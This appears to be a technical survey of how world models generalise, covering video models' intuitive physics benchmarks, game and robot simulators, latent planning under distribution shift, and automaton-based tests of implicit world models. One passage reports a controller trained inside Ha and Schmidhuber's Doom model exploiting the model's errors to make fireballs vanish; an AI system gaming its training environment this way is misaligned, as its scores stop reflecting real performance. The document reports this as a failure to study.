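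The errors with materials resemble the bias towards common rules that Xiao and colleagues found. Unusual materials tended to behave like average ones. Most models gave rubber more friction than plastic, but they hardly distinguished the viscosity of honey from that of thinner liquids. The models were also better at showing a ball rolling down a ramp than its collision with a block at the bottom. Upadhyay and colleagues suggest that obstructed ramps are rarer in the training data, but this remains a guess without access to those data.

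### Surprise at impossible events

The measure that Yuan and colleagues used to choose clips comes from an earlier test of understanding. Developmental psychologists show infants two similar scenes, one of which breaks a physical rule, and record whether they look longer at the impossible one. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) adapts this method, known as violation of expectation, to V-JEPA, the predecessor of V-JEPA 2. The measure of surprise is the error in the model's predicted latents. The model passes if its surprise is higher for the impossible video in a pair, such as one in which a ball rolls behind a screen and never reappears.

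This test suits models that cannot generate images, and it rules out rendering errors as a cause of failure. Pairing the videos also controls for how hard a scene is to predict. V-JEPA identified the impossible video in 98% of pairs from the IntPhys benchmark, 66% from GRASP and 62% from InfLevel-lab. None of these benchmarks was in its training data. VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, and two language models that accept video did little better than untrained networks.

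Untrained networks are a useful baseline because their accuracy is not always 50%. On GRASP's tests of whether one object supports another, untrained networks reached 58% and V-JEPA models reached 98%. The trained models had no significant advantage over untrained ones on GRASP for colour constancy, solidity or collisions, and on InfLevel-lab they had one only for object permanence. They therefore seem to capture whether objects persist and keep their shape better than how objects interact. Garrido and colleagues found above-chance results even after training on 128 hours of video, and argue that a network does not need built-in knowledge of objects to learn such regularities. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, a 2025 opinion paper, is more sceptical about learning from video alone.

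IntPhys uses plain scenes with few objects. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) is a harder version built in a game engine, with realistic backgrounds, moving cameras and longer periods in which objects are hidden. Its videos come in sets of four. In one set, a silver ball rolls down a path that either does or does not contain a brick, and it either changes course or rolls straight on. In the two possible videos, the ball changes course when the brick is there and rolls straight on when it isn't. The other two videos swap these outcomes and are impossible. A model therefore cannot do well by always treating one kind of motion or scene as impossible.

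| Model | IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% | 54.7% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 57.5% | 56.4% |
| Cosmos-4B | 85.4% | 49.4% | 48.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4% | 55.6% | 56.1% |
| People | – | 96.4% | 92.4% |

These figures overstate the models' performance because, on the main set, Bordes and colleagues report each model's best run, often from about a dozen with different settings. For people, they report the majority verdict of three. They publish the held-out videos without the answers, which makes it harder for a future model to succeed by having trained on them.

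The drop from 98% to 54% is the clearest sign in this line of work that high scores on simple scenes may not carry over to more complex ones. It does not establish that V-JEPA lacks the concepts being tested. The models process short windows of frames, so they cannot keep track of an object that stays hidden for longer than the window, even if they have learned object permanence. But the longer memory demands do not fully explain the low scores, since the models also stayed near chance with a fixed camera, the setting closest to the older benchmarks.

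Cosmos-4B scored 85% on IntPhys, within two points of V-JEPA 2, which complicates Garrido and colleagues' conclusion that predicting learned features is what matters. Cosmos predicts the codes of an autoencoder built for generating video, an approach Bordes and colleagues class with pixel prediction. V-JEPA 2 scores only 56% on hidden violations, yet it improves Physics-IQ results when it chooses between generated clips. A likely reason is that errors in generated clips often happen in plain view, where detecting them requires no memory.

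### Pairs of nearly identical pictures

Tests that judge one clip at a time can miss a model that generates the same clip for two scenes whose real outcomes differ, because each clip looks plausible on its own. Luo and colleagues addressed this weakness in November 2026 with FlipTest, a benchmark with three levels that covers 11 video models.

The first level has 300 pairs of opening frames, with one frame on each side of a tipping point. In one pair, a cube rests near the edge of a desk, with its centre of mass 2.9 centimetres inside the edge in one frame and 2.9 centimetres beyond it in the other. Half the pairs come from a physics simulator and half show realistic everyday scenes. The prompt describes both possible outcomes but not what determines which one occurs. Each model generates one clip per frame, and two language models, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.8 Flash, judge which outcome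 the clip shows. A pair counts as solved only if both judges find the correct outcome in both clips.

The best model, Google's Gemini Omni Flash 1.1, solved 31.3% of the realistic pairs and 5.3% of the simulated ones, an average of 18.3%. Tossing a coin for each outcome would solve ½ × ½, or 25%. A model does worse than this when it shows the same outcome in both clips of a pair. If it makes the cube fall in both, it is right about one frame and wrong about the other, so it doesn't solve the pair. Among pairs in which both clips were clear, the models showed the same outcome in 72% of the realistic ones and 89% of the simulated ones. They showed different outcomes in only 11% of the simulated pairs. Guessing which outcome belonged to which frame would solve half of those, or 5.5% of the total, almost exactly what the best models achieved.

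A score below 25% thus means that the models rarely change their prediction, not that they predict the opposite of what happens. In Luo and colleagues' counts for all 11 models, when the two clips in a pair clearly differed, the outcomes were the right way round in 307 of 362 realistic pairs (85%) and 60 of 102 simulated pairs (59%). The models evidently pick up something relevant in the realistic pictures. Luo and colleagues attribute this to familiar visual cues, such as a cup that visibly hangs over an edge, which the simulated pairs largely remove.

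A model could also pass the first level by changing its answer whenever the picture changes at all. The second level therefore uses four equally spaced positions, at distances $-3\delta$, $-\delta$, $+\delta$ and $+3\delta$ from the tipping point. Only the middle step crosses it. Luo and colleagues define selective sensitivity as

$$\text{SS} = P(\text{flip on the middle step}) - P(\text{flip on an outer step}),$$

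which is zero both for a model that never changes its answer and for one that changes it at random.

The third level uses 30 positions across the whole range, most of them near the tipping point, and plots how often the event occurs at each. The true curve jumps from 0 to 1 at the tipping point, so the plot shows whether a model has the boundary in the wrong place or has no boundary.

| Level | Measure | Result without any information | Video models | Language models given the same frames |
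|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | Pairs solved | 25% | 5.7 to 18.3% | 87.3% (realistic pairs only) |
| Controls | Selective sensitivity | 0 | −0.07 to +0.07 | +0.46 |
| Sweeps | Rise in the event's frequency across the boundary | 0 | 0.00 to +0.06 | +0.58 and +0.62 |

With only one clip per frame, the first level cannot distinguish a model that is reasonably uncertain near the tipping point from one that has not learned how the cube's position affects the outcome. The sweeps can, because an uncertain model would still generate the event more often as the cube moved outwards. For the three video models tested, the event's frequency stayed flat even at the ends of the range, far from the tipping point.

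### Locating the failure

A video model has to read the state from the picture, predict what follows and draw it. To test the drawing alone, Luo and colleagues put the true outcome in the prompt. Gemini Omni Flash then produced the right clips for 73.7% of pairs, up from 18.3%. Only one judge scored this version, but that explains little of the gain, because using the same judge alone on the original version raises the result for realistic pairs only from 31.3% to 34.7%. Drawing therefore accounts for some of the model's failures, but not most of them.

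The team also gave the opening frames to Gemini 4 Argon, a language model that accepts images. When it wrote and ran code to measure the picture, it solved 93.3% of the realistic pairs and got more than 99% of the sweep frames right. Another version rebuilt the scene in a physics simulator, but this changed the answer in only 4 of 761 cases, because the outcome was easy to work out once the model had measured the overhang or the gap.

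Luo and colleagues conclude that video models fail mainly at reading the state. The agent's results show that the picture contains enough information to determine the outcome, although comparing the agent with the video models is not fair, because a typical agent run took about ten minutes. The evidence also shows that the failure mostly occurs before the drawing stage. It does not show whether the video model fails at reading or at reasoning, because a prompt that reveals the outcome makes both unnecessary. Wan, for example, might register the overhang accurately but not connect it with falling.

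The two judges agreed on 85.8% of the clips, and Gemini 3.6 Flash matched human labels on 79% of a sample of 600, so the scores contain some error. A pair also counts as failed if either clip is unclear or the judges disagree, which lowers the scores of models that render poorly. CogVideoX failed 115 of its 150 simulated pairs for this reason. Random guessing never produces an unclear clip, so the comparison with 25% is inexact. But strict scoring does not explain the main result, because leaving out all pairs with unclear clips or disagreements raises Gemini Omni Flash only from 18.3% to 22%, and no other model does better. Errors by the judges are also unlikely to explain the results at the second level, because the same judges assess clips from both sides of the boundary.

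Only 59 of the 300 frames in the benchmark's realistic half come from footage that the team filmed. The others are edited photographs or synthetic stills, so their correct outcomes are what the team intended, not what anyone observed. Edits might also leave misleading shadows or contact points. Doubtful labels could therefore move the 31.3% in either direction, but they don't explain the models' poor performance, because the models did worse on the simulated half, where the team ran every scene to confirm its outcome.

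FlipTest has another advantage when the training data are unknown. A model that has seen many cubes on desks can more easily draw a cube falling, but this experience does not help much with two pictures that differ by a few centimetres unless the model has learned that the difference matters. Success on FlipTest would therefore be stronger evidence of generalisation than success on Physics-IQ, at least until developers start training on such pairs. However, FlipTest is narrow in scope, covering mostly rigid objects, with a single deciding quantity and a single opening frame.

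### The case for optimism

In September 2025, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind, three of whom had also worked on Physics-IQ, drew a much more hopeful conclusion about the company's Veo 3 model. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, they report that it can do many tasks nobody explicitly trained it to do, including outlining objects, detecting edges, recognising what objects can be used for, simulating tool use, and solving some mazes and symmetry puzzles. They compare this with language models, which acquired general abilities from predicting text, and expect video models to become general-purpose vision systems.

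These results are evidence that models learn more from video prediction than what typical clips look like. But the training data are unknown, and a task may appear in them even if the model was not explicitly trained for it. Online video, for example, includes people solving mazes. Success on a task outside everyday footage would be more convincing. *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?* (2025) describes later work on such a task, which found that video generators could outline anatomical structures in CT scans and forecast later phases of a scan.

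The best Physics-IQ score among systems that take in several frames also rose from 29.5 to 62.64 within 2025. Some of the increase may reflect the benchmark's popularity, since its recordings have been public from the start and, as Rädsch and colleagues point out, developers now optimise for it.

The hopeful and discouraging findings may be compatible, because the tests require different things of a model. A model solving a maze on screen can work step by step, with each frame showing the progress so far. In FlipTest, it must extract one precise quantity from the first frame and commit to an outcome. Wan 2.2 did no better on FlipTest after extra training on visual puzzles. The version tuned for reasoning, VBVR-Wan2.2, comes from a project whose synthetic clips cover 200 tasks, many of them physical. It solved 14.0% of FlipTest pairs, the same share as Wan 2.2 without the extra training.

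## Models that respond to actions in games and simulated robot tasks

A world model that takes actions as input can face inputs outside its training data even when the environment stays the same. The recordings contain only the actions their players chose in response to what they saw. Suppose the person who recorded the ball clips pushed the ball only when it was slow, so its speed never exceeded 4. If a new player pushes a ball already moving at 4, the model has to predict a transition that none of the recordings contain. A model that follows the clipping rule will keep the ball's speed at 4, and every later frame will be wrong too.

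### How errors grow in a rollout

A rollout can also drift away from the training data without any unusual player. During training, a model usually predicts each frame from real frames. In a rollout it receives its own output, which is slightly wrong. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest error that the model adds in one step, and $L$ the factor by which a step magnifies the error already present. The error after $k$ steps then satisfies

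$$e_k \le L\,e_{k-1} + \varepsilon, \qquad\text{so}\qquad e_k \le \varepsilon\,\frac{L^k-1}{L-1} \quad (L \neq 1).$$

After 60 steps the bound is just under $10\varepsilon$ if $L = 0.9$, $60\varepsilon$ if $L = 1$ and about $3{,}000\varepsilon$ if $L = 1.1$. These bounds are optimistic because they treat $\varepsilon$ as fixed. The model continues from its own predicted frames, so once those stop looking like its training data, its one-step error rises and the next frame is even less accurate.

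In *Diffusion Models Are Real-Time Game Engines*, Valevski, Leviathan and colleagues (2024) describe GameNGen, a network that simulates the game Doom at 20 frames per second. They adapted an image generator, Stable Diffusion, to predict the next frame from the last 64 frames and actions. When they trained it only on clean frames, the picture degraded badly after 20 to 30 frames, even with the player standing still. They kept the picture stable by adding random noise to the past frames during training and giving the model the noise level as an input, so that it learned to continue correctly from flawed frames.

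This keeps the frames realistic, but simulated runs still diverged from the real game within a few steps, mostly because small differences in the player's speed added up. A sharp frame that shows the player slightly too far to the left looks like any other frame of Doom, so the model cannot detect the error.

The training objective matters as well. *Diffusion for World Modeling* (2024) introduced DIAMOND, an agent that learns to play Atari games inside a diffusion model. The team trained two kinds of diffusion model, DDPM and the newer EDM, with the same network on the same 100,000 frames of Breakout. With at most ten noise-removal steps per frame, DDPM quickly drifted away from realistic frames, while EDM was much more stable over 1,000 frames.

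### A controller that exploits the model's errors

Training an agent inside a world model tests the model harder than a human player does, because training favours any behaviour that scores well in the model, including behaviour that exploits its mistakes. Ha and Schmidhuber described an early case in 2018. In a Doom task called Take Cover, monsters throw fireballs from across a room, and the score is the number of time steps the agent survives, up to 2,100. The world model learned from 10,000 runs of an agent acting at random, and it predicted both the next latent and whether the agent would die. Ha and Schmidhuber then trained a controller with 1,088 parameters entirely inside the model.

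In early experiments, the controller found movements that stopped the model's monsters from firing during some runs. When a fireball did begin to form, the controller could make it vanish by moving. Neither trick works in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that such a controller usually reaches states far from the training data, where the model is wrong. They had also given the controller the recurrent network's hidden state, which made it easier to find actions that manipulated the model.

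To make exploitation harder, they made the model's predictions more random by raising the temperature, a setting that controls how widely the model samples from its predicted distribution. At a temperature of 1, the model samples from the distribution as learned.

| Temperature in training | Average survival in the model | Average survival in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
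| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the controller did almost perfectly in the model but no better in the real game than random play, which averaged 210. These results are poor examples of exploitation, because at a temperature of 0.1 the model always produced the most likely continuation, and its monsters never fired whatever the agent did. The controller therefore had nothing to exploit or learn. The improvement from 868 to 1,092 when the temperature rose above 1 is better evidence that extra randomness helps. At 1.30, the average in the real game fell to 753, although survival times varied much less from run to run. Finding the best temperature required scores from the real game, so the model still has to be checked against it.

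For harder tasks, Ha and Schmidhuber proposed running each new controller in the real environment, adding the results to the training data and retraining the model. This addresses the cause, since the new data come from the states that the controller visits. The problem persists in newer systems without such corrections. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *stable-worldmodel*, trained several models on fixed recordings of a pushing task. TD-MPC2, which normally collects new data as it learns, succeeded in 12% of cases, compared with 94% for the best model. Maes and colleagues suspect that TD-MPC2 chose unfamiliar actions for which its predictions were wrong.

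### Playable game models

Most evidence about playable models comes from their developers, and much of it consists of selected examples, but Valevski and colleagues measured how realistic GameNGen looks. Ten people saw short clips of the simulation beside clips of the real game, and picked out the real one 58% of the time for 1.6-second clips and 60% for 3.2-second clips. For three-second clips taken after five to ten minutes of play, they were right 50% of the time, no better than guessing. This is good evidence that the picture does not decay over long sessions, but weak evidence of accuracy, because people watching a three-second clip cannot tell that a monster killed a minute ago has come back.

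The team also measured the effect of exploration by training one model on recordings of an agent that learned to play and another on recordings of random play, then testing both on human play. They scored the models by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which rises as the squared pixel error falls. The table gives the results after three seconds of simulation.

| Distance from the start of the game | Learning agent's data (dB) | Random play data (dB) |
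|---|---|---|
| Near | 20.9 | 20.2 |
| Middle | 20.2 | 16.5 |
| Far | 17.5 | 15.4 |

The difference at middle distances means that the squared error is more than twice as large for the model trained on random play. A random player seldom gets that far. Even the learning agent did not explore every part of the game, and the team gives only examples of wrong behaviour in the places it missed. DIAMOND has the same weakness. A version trained on 87 hours of people playing one map of the shooting game Counter-Strike drifted more often in areas that players seldom visited. Its developers left measuring this to later work.

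Valevski and colleagues warn that GameNGen may create an enemy if the player shoots repeatedly, because the agent in its training recordings rarely shot without enemies present. A shot in those recordings is evidence that an enemy is near, but a player may shoot at an empty wall. Random play would break the link between shooting and enemies, but it would also explore less of the game, so a good training set probably needs both random play and play by a trained agent. GameNGen's recordings do include the agent's early, nearly random play.

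In DIAMOND's Counter-Strike model, a player can jump again in mid-air, which the real game does not allow. The developers explain that players rarely tried this, so the model never learned that the game ignores the jump key in mid-air. Nearly all of the recordings fit both "jumping lifts the player" and "jumping lifts a player who is on the ground" equally well. The model extended the first rule, which is wrong, to unfamiliar cases.

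Long sessions also test memory. GameNGen receives just over three seconds of history. It keeps track of health and ammunition for much longer, but those numbers are visible on the screen. DIAMOND may generate a different weapon or part of the map after the player walks up to a wall and loses sight of the surroundings. Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) announced *Genie 3*, a Google DeepMind model that creates playable worlds from text and lets users type in events, such as a change in the weather. They say that its visual memory lasts up to one minute and its sessions a few minutes, and acknowledge that the range of actions is limited. The announcement supports these statements with recordings rather than measurements.

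There is even less evidence on altered games. When Valevski and colleagues pasted monsters from an advanced level into frames of an early one, GameNGen often generated frames in which the monsters moved, shot at the player and caused damage. It also continued from frames with added walls, doors or pools. The model had seen both the monsters and the places, so these are new combinations of familiar elements. The team calls the results preliminary, and none of the examples changes a rule of the game, such as how far a player can jump.

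### Eight kinds of physical interaction

In *ACWM-Phys* (May 2026), Xue, Chen and colleagues come closer to a controlled test. Their benchmark contains eight simulated environments that cover rigid objects, deformable objects, particles and jointed arms. For each environment, they trained a separate video diffusion model with about 200 million parameters, using 1,000 to 1,987 recorded trajectories and a frozen, pretrained autoencoder. The model receives the first frame and the full sequence of actions and generates all the other frames together, so its errors in the main test do not come from feeding its own output back in.

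The team measured the mean squared error over all pixels, two standard measures of image similarity, and a masked error that concentrates on the parts of the picture that move. For each pixel $i$, they find the largest change $m_i$ from the first frame of the real video and compute

$$\text{masked error} = \frac{\sum_{t,i} w_i\,(\hat x_{t,i} - x_{t,i})^2}{\sum_{t,i} w_i}, \qquad w_i = 0.01 + m_i .$$

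A motionless background therefore has little effect on the error. The errors in the table are in thousandths, and each pair lists the familiar test first and the shifted test second.

| Environment | Numbers per action | Change in the shifted test | Error over all pixels | Masked error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push cubes | 2 | Positions near the table's edges, more cubes | 2.92 / 2.95 | 11.4 / 7.5 |
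| Stack cubes | 7 | New placement directions | 5.52 / 7.00 | 10.9 / 13.4 |
| Push a rope | 2 | Length 3.1 m instead of 2.0–2.8 m | 0.21 / 0.33 | 2.6 / 12.9 |
| Move a cloth | 3 | New sizes and starting arrangements | 10.67 / 23.82 | 63.7 / 93.7 |
| Push sand | 7 | More sand, new layouts | 0.52 / 1.53 | 6.2 / 15.5 |
| Pour water | 4 | Much more or less water | 2.63 / 3.49 | 11.8 / 14.2 |
| Seven-joint arm | 7 | Larger workspace | 1.43 / 6.56 | 13.5 / 53.8 |
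| Two-joint arm | 2 | Goals in excluded corners | 0.26 / 0.27 | 5.6 / 8.9 |

The error over all pixels barely changed for pushing cubes and moving the two-joint arm, but it more than doubled for cloth, nearly tripled for sand and rose 4.6-fold for the seven-joint arm. Since the two arms belong to the same physical category, Xue and colleagues attribute the difference to task complexity.

That explanation makes sense. A few numbers describe a cube's position and angle, and a push works the same way near the edge of a table as in the middle. Each action also gives the pusher's target position directly. A cloth, by contrast, can fold in countless ways, and each fold changes what the cloth touches next. For the seven-joint arm, the actions are changes in joint angles, so the model has to combine all seven to work out where the hand will be, and an error at the shoulder shifts the rest of the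 arm. In the larger workspace, the generated arm moved plausibly but was consistently in the wrong place.

However, the table does not give a reliable ranking of the kinds of physics, because the size of the shift differs between environments. A rope 11% longer than any in training is not obviously comparable to a larger workspace. The test sets also differ in difficulty. The masked error for pushing cubes fell in the shifted test, which cannot mean that the model has learned more about unfamiliar cubes than familiar ones. The error for cloth also fell, by about half, when the team let the two arms holding it move independently. Training a model on the shifted cases would show how hard they are in themselves.

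Xue and colleagues conclude that the models rely on visual patterns instead of fully learning the physics. The videos give this some support, since cubes sometimes disappeared, part of the water vanished and sand piles shrank, much as objects vanished in Kang and colleagues' clips. Pixel error alone cannot establish the conclusion, because a model that predicts a cloth's behaviour correctly but draws it badly will also score poorly.

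Several changes reduced the errors. Increasing the model from 200 to 800 million parameters cut the seven-joint arm's shifted error by 32% and its familiar error by 19%, whereas Kang and colleagues found no such benefit from size. The larger model's shifted error was still nearly four times its familiar one. Feeding in the actions through separate attention layers halved the arm's familiar error but cut the shifted error by only 30%, so the relative gap widened. More data helped with pushing cubes, where the shifted error was 11% higher than the familiar one with a quarter of the trajectories and 1% higher with all of them.

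### Planning when one factor changes

A robot does not need perfect images if its model helps it choose the right actions. Several latent world models support planning towards a goal image. The planner encodes the current image and the goal, samples a few hundred action sequences, and runs the model on each. It scores a sequence by how close the predicted latent ends up to the goal's latent,

$$J = \lVert \hat z_{t+H} - z_{\text{goal}} \rVert^2,$$

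and samples new sequences around the best ones. After several rounds it carries out the winner, looks at the result and may plan again. An unfamiliar scene can therefore cause failure through wrong predictions or because distance between latents no longer reflects distance from the goal.

Maes and colleagues changed one property at a time in Push-T, a task in which a round pusher must move a T-shaped block into a given position. LeWM and PLDM learn their encoders from recordings of the task, while DINO-WM uses a frozen encoder pretrained on ordinary images. The table shows the percentage of successful plans.

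| Change | LeWM | PLDM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8 | 50.8 | 20.0 |
| Colour of pusher | 12 | 8 | 18 |
| Colour of block | 22 | 18 | 18 |
| Colour of background | 6 | 6 | 10 |
| Size of pusher | 22 | 18 | 4 |
| Size of block | 20 | 18 | 16 |
| Shape of pusher | 26 | 52 | 18 |
| Shape of block | 12 | 14 | 8 |

Colour has no effect on how the block moves, yet LeWM and PLDM lost more than half of their successes when it changed. DINO-WM lost little when the pusher or block changed colour, but its success rate was already too low to fall much. Before any property changed, all three models were also far below the 94%, 78% and 92% they reached in the team's standard Push-T test, so the conditions were harder from the start.

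Nazirjonov, Prasanna and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *Better Slots, Better Worlds*. When objects changed colour in Push-T, LeWM's success collapsed, DINO-WM's fell moderately, and a model that assigns a separate latent to each object held up best. That model uses frozen, pretrained image features, which the team credits for most of its robustness. This is plausible, since the encoder's earlier training probably included every colour in the test. But LeWM also compresses the whole image into one vector, which a new background can alter completely, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining.

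No model in the study generalised to new object shapes, not even the models that used a separate latent for each object. Shape, unlike colour, changes what happens when objects touch, so good image features are not enough.

*AdaJEPA* (Wang, Bounou and colleagues, 2026) found that changes to mass and damping did surprisingly little harm to a model that had learned to steer a point through a maze by applying forces. With one of the two planners tested, it reached 82.7% of goals under normal conditions. It reached 77.3% when the mass was a fifth of normal, and the same share when the damping was 20 times as strong. The team suggests that the model infers the new dynamics from its three frames of history. Frequent replanning probably helps too, because each new plan starts from the point's actual position. High success is therefore weak evidence that the model predicts the new motion correctly.

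Accurate predictions also do not guarantee good plans. Maes and colleagues found that prediction errors for successful and failed plans largely overlapped. A planner only has to rank action sequences, so an error that affects all of them equally does not change its choice. *ATM* (2026) reports that across three tasks, planning success depended more on how well the action could be identified from the change in latents than on prediction loss. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) replaces the learned model with the real simulator to separate prediction errors from other causes of failure. It finds that a model can guide planning only when the target lies near the end of the imagined trajectory.

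Training on more block shapes modestly improved success on new ones. Wang, Bounou and colleagues kept the training set at 16,000 trajectories and tested their models on unseen shapes. The success rate was 45.8% after training on one shape and 51.9% after training on four. Both results use the team's method, AdaJEPA, which updates part of the model during the task. After each short series of actions, it compares the predicted latents with those of the observed images and takes one training step to reduce the error.

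This updating often helped more than extra training trajectories. It raised success on familiar shapes from 28.1% to 60.8% for a model trained on 1,000 trajectories of a single shape, while a model trained on 16 times as many trajectories reached 43.5% without updating. In mazes with unseen layouts, success rose from 53.3% to 78.7% when the team updated the layers that worked best there. A model that needs these updates has learned enough from the old mazes to adjust to a new one within a few steps, but it has not generalised to the new maze in advance.

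## Checking whether a model treats equivalent histories as the same state

Pixel errors and planning scores measure how well a model handles particular cases. Some researchers instead compare a model's outputs after different histories to test whether they depend only on the state each history leads to. Two routes that end at the same street corner can be continued in the same ways, so a model that has learned the street map should allow the same continuations after both, even if it has never seen either route. If the routes end at different corners, the continuations it allows should eventually differ.

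Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into two tests in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. The tests apply to deterministic finite automata, which are worlds with finitely many states and fixed rules for moving between them. They build on the Myhill-Nerode theorem, which implies that for any two different states in the smallest automaton for a set of rules, at least one continuation is possible from one state but not the other. These states resemble causal states, but they depend on which futures are possible, not on how probable each one is.

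### Two tests in a corridor of four squares

A corridor has squares numbered 1 to 4. A walker starts on square 1 and moves one step left (L) or right (R) at a time. Walls block L on square 1 and R on square 4. The histories R and RRL both end on square 2, while RR ends on square 3.

Squares 2 and 3 allow the same next moves, so a test that looks one move ahead cannot distinguish them. A test that looks two moves ahead can, because RR is possible from square 2 but hits the wall from square 3. The Myhill-Nerode boundary between two states is the set of continuations that are possible from the first state and fail from the second only at their last move. For squares 2 and 3, the only such continuation of up to two moves is RR.

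Sequence compression uses pairs of histories that lead to the same state. A model passes if it accepts the same continuations after both, where accepting a continuation means giving each of its moves a probability above a threshold $\epsilon$, normally 0.01. Sequence distinction uses pairs that lead to different states. If $B$ is the true boundary and $A(s)$ is the set of continuations that the model accepts after history $s$, then

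$$\text{distinction recall} = \frac{|B \cap (A(s_1) \setminus A(s_2))|}{|B|}.$$

Distinction precision works in the other direction. It is the share of the model's own boundary that also separates the true states.

The table compares three possible models of the corridor. After R, RR and RRL, all three allow both L and R, which is correct.

| Model | Compression, R and RRL | Distinction recall, R and RR |
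|---|---|---|
| Correct rules | Pass | 1 |
| Allows both moves everywhere | Pass | 0 |
| Ignores left moves when tracking position | Fail | 1 |

The third model places the walker on square 3 after RRL, so it rejects the continuation RR there but accepts it after R.

A model whose next moves are exactly right after every possible history must have the correct rules, but a model whose next moves are nearly perfect may have learned little about them. Vafa, Chen and colleagues give the example of Connect Four on a board with 1,000 rows, played until it is full. A model that picks one of the seven columns at random, without tracking the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

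### Taxi routes through Manhattan

The team trained transformers to predict turns on a street map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence contained an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions, but no map or coordinates. One model learned from shortest paths between the endpoints of real taxi rides, another from shortest paths with simulated traffic, and a third from random walks.

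The shortest-path model found the shortest route for 97% of the origin-destination pairs held out from training. The team then forced detours by replacing some of each model's moves with random legal ones, always keeping the destination reachable.

| Measure | Shortest paths | Shortest paths with traffic | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal next moves (rounded) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Compression | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
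| Distinction precision | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| Distinction recall | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Valid routes, no detours | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 10% of moves replaced | 8% | 3% | 100% |
| Valid routes, 75% of moves replaced | 0% | 0% | 74% |

To visualise the errors, the team drew the map implied by 6,400 routes from the random-walk model. Their algorithm kept the real intersections, used real streets wherever it could, and added a street only when the model made an illegal move. The map had streets labelled north-west that headed east, and flyovers above other streets. When the team put random errors into correct routes at the same rate, the map stayed much closer to the real one, so the model's errors are worse than random ones. The algorithm built the map from the model's routes, so it is not a picture of anything stored in the network.

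Training data mattered just as much in Othello. A model trained on championship games scored 0.00 on compression and 0.27 on distinction recall, while one trained on synthetic games scored 0.98 and 1.00. When the team replaced 10% of moves at random, 5% of the first model's games stayed legal, compared with 97% of the second's.

The team also gave eight language models puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fully determined the seating, but scored only 0.21 on compression and 0.56 on distinction recall. Much stronger models have since replaced all eight, so these scores are weak evidence about current models.

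Part of the effect of training data may come from the scoring, which counts any move below a probability threshold as illegal. Champions avoid many legal moves, and a shortest route uses few of the legal turns, so a model trained on such data should give the other moves a low probability even if it has learned the rules perfectly. However, the detour results show the same contrast, and they do not depend on a threshold.

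The random-walk model's results also depend on the threshold. In the team's own checks, its compression score rose from 0.16 at a threshold of 0.1 to 0.79 at 0.0001 and 0.99 at 0.000001. Distinction recall was still 0.97 at 0.0001 but fell to 0.11 at 0.000001. Together, the two scores at 0.0001 look much better than the headline score of 0.50, though the team concludes that every model is incoherent at every threshold.

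The compression test is also strict. The team samples 30 continuations after one history, and the pair fails if the probability of any move in them falls below the threshold after the other history. With 50 moves per continuation, about half of all pairs would fail if each move had an independent one-in-2,000 chance of failing.

### A map that the model sometimes misreads

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found a detailed map inside the same random-walk model. They averaged the model's activations over many visits to each intersection, then identified the taxi's position by finding the average closest to the current activations. This method was right at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of intersections. They also edited the activations to move the taxi's encoded position to another intersection one step from the destination. In 93% of 200 test scenes,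 the model then chose the move that leads to the destination from the new position. It never chose that move without the edit, so the model uses the encoded position.

Beckmann and colleagues trace the illegal moves to errors in locating the taxi. The vectors for thousands of intersections overlap, so when the signal for the true intersection weakens, the signal for a wrong one can exceed it. This happens mostly late in rides that are still far from their destination. States with at least 60 moves made and at least 20 to go make up 0.1% of states in ordinary rides. In rides like those used to draw the map, they make up 5.4% of states but account for 57% of illegal moves.

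A low score on the compression test can also mean that the continuation is long and difficult, even when the model has correctly located the taxi after both histories. In all 146 pairs of histories that Beckmann and colleagues examined, both histories decoded to the correct shared intersection, even in the 94 pairs that failed the test. In another experiment, they kept pairs of 12-move routes fixed and changed only the destination. The compression score fell from 0.98 for the nearest destinations to 0.17 for the farthest, as illegal moves became more common.

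These results are strong evidence against the original conclusion that the random-walk model is "very far from recovering the true street map", but the behavioural problem remains. Continuously strengthening the signal for the correct intersection raised the compression score only from 0.52 to 0.69, and an accurate internal map doesn't help a user who follows an illegal direction. The results also don't extend to the models trained on shortest paths. With the same method, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 13% of intersections in the model trained on plain shortest paths and 17% in the one trained with traffic.

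Longer training helps somewhat. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained models on the random walks for six passes over the data instead of one. The table shows their results for four training objectives, with 75% of moves replaced in the detour test.

| Training objective | Compression | Valid routes with detours |
|---|---|---|
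| Next move | 0.65 | 85% |
| Several future moves, predicted separately | 0.64 | 95% |
| Several future moves, predicted jointly | 0.32 | 87% |
| Next move and the model's own next latent | 0.71 | 95% |

Predicting the next latent gave the best scores, as Teoh and colleagues emphasise, but the table also shows that compression is a poor guide to how well these models handle detours. The model with by far the lowest compression score handled them slightly better than the one trained only on next moves. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that predicting several moves ahead improved both measures for models trained on shortest paths, though with detours on only 1% of moves.

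### Learning a new task from a few examples

A model may contain a good representation of the world and still not use it when learning something new. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) test for this with an "inductive bias probe". Unlike an ordinary probe, it fine-tunes the whole model on small new tasks and compares the resulting predictions.

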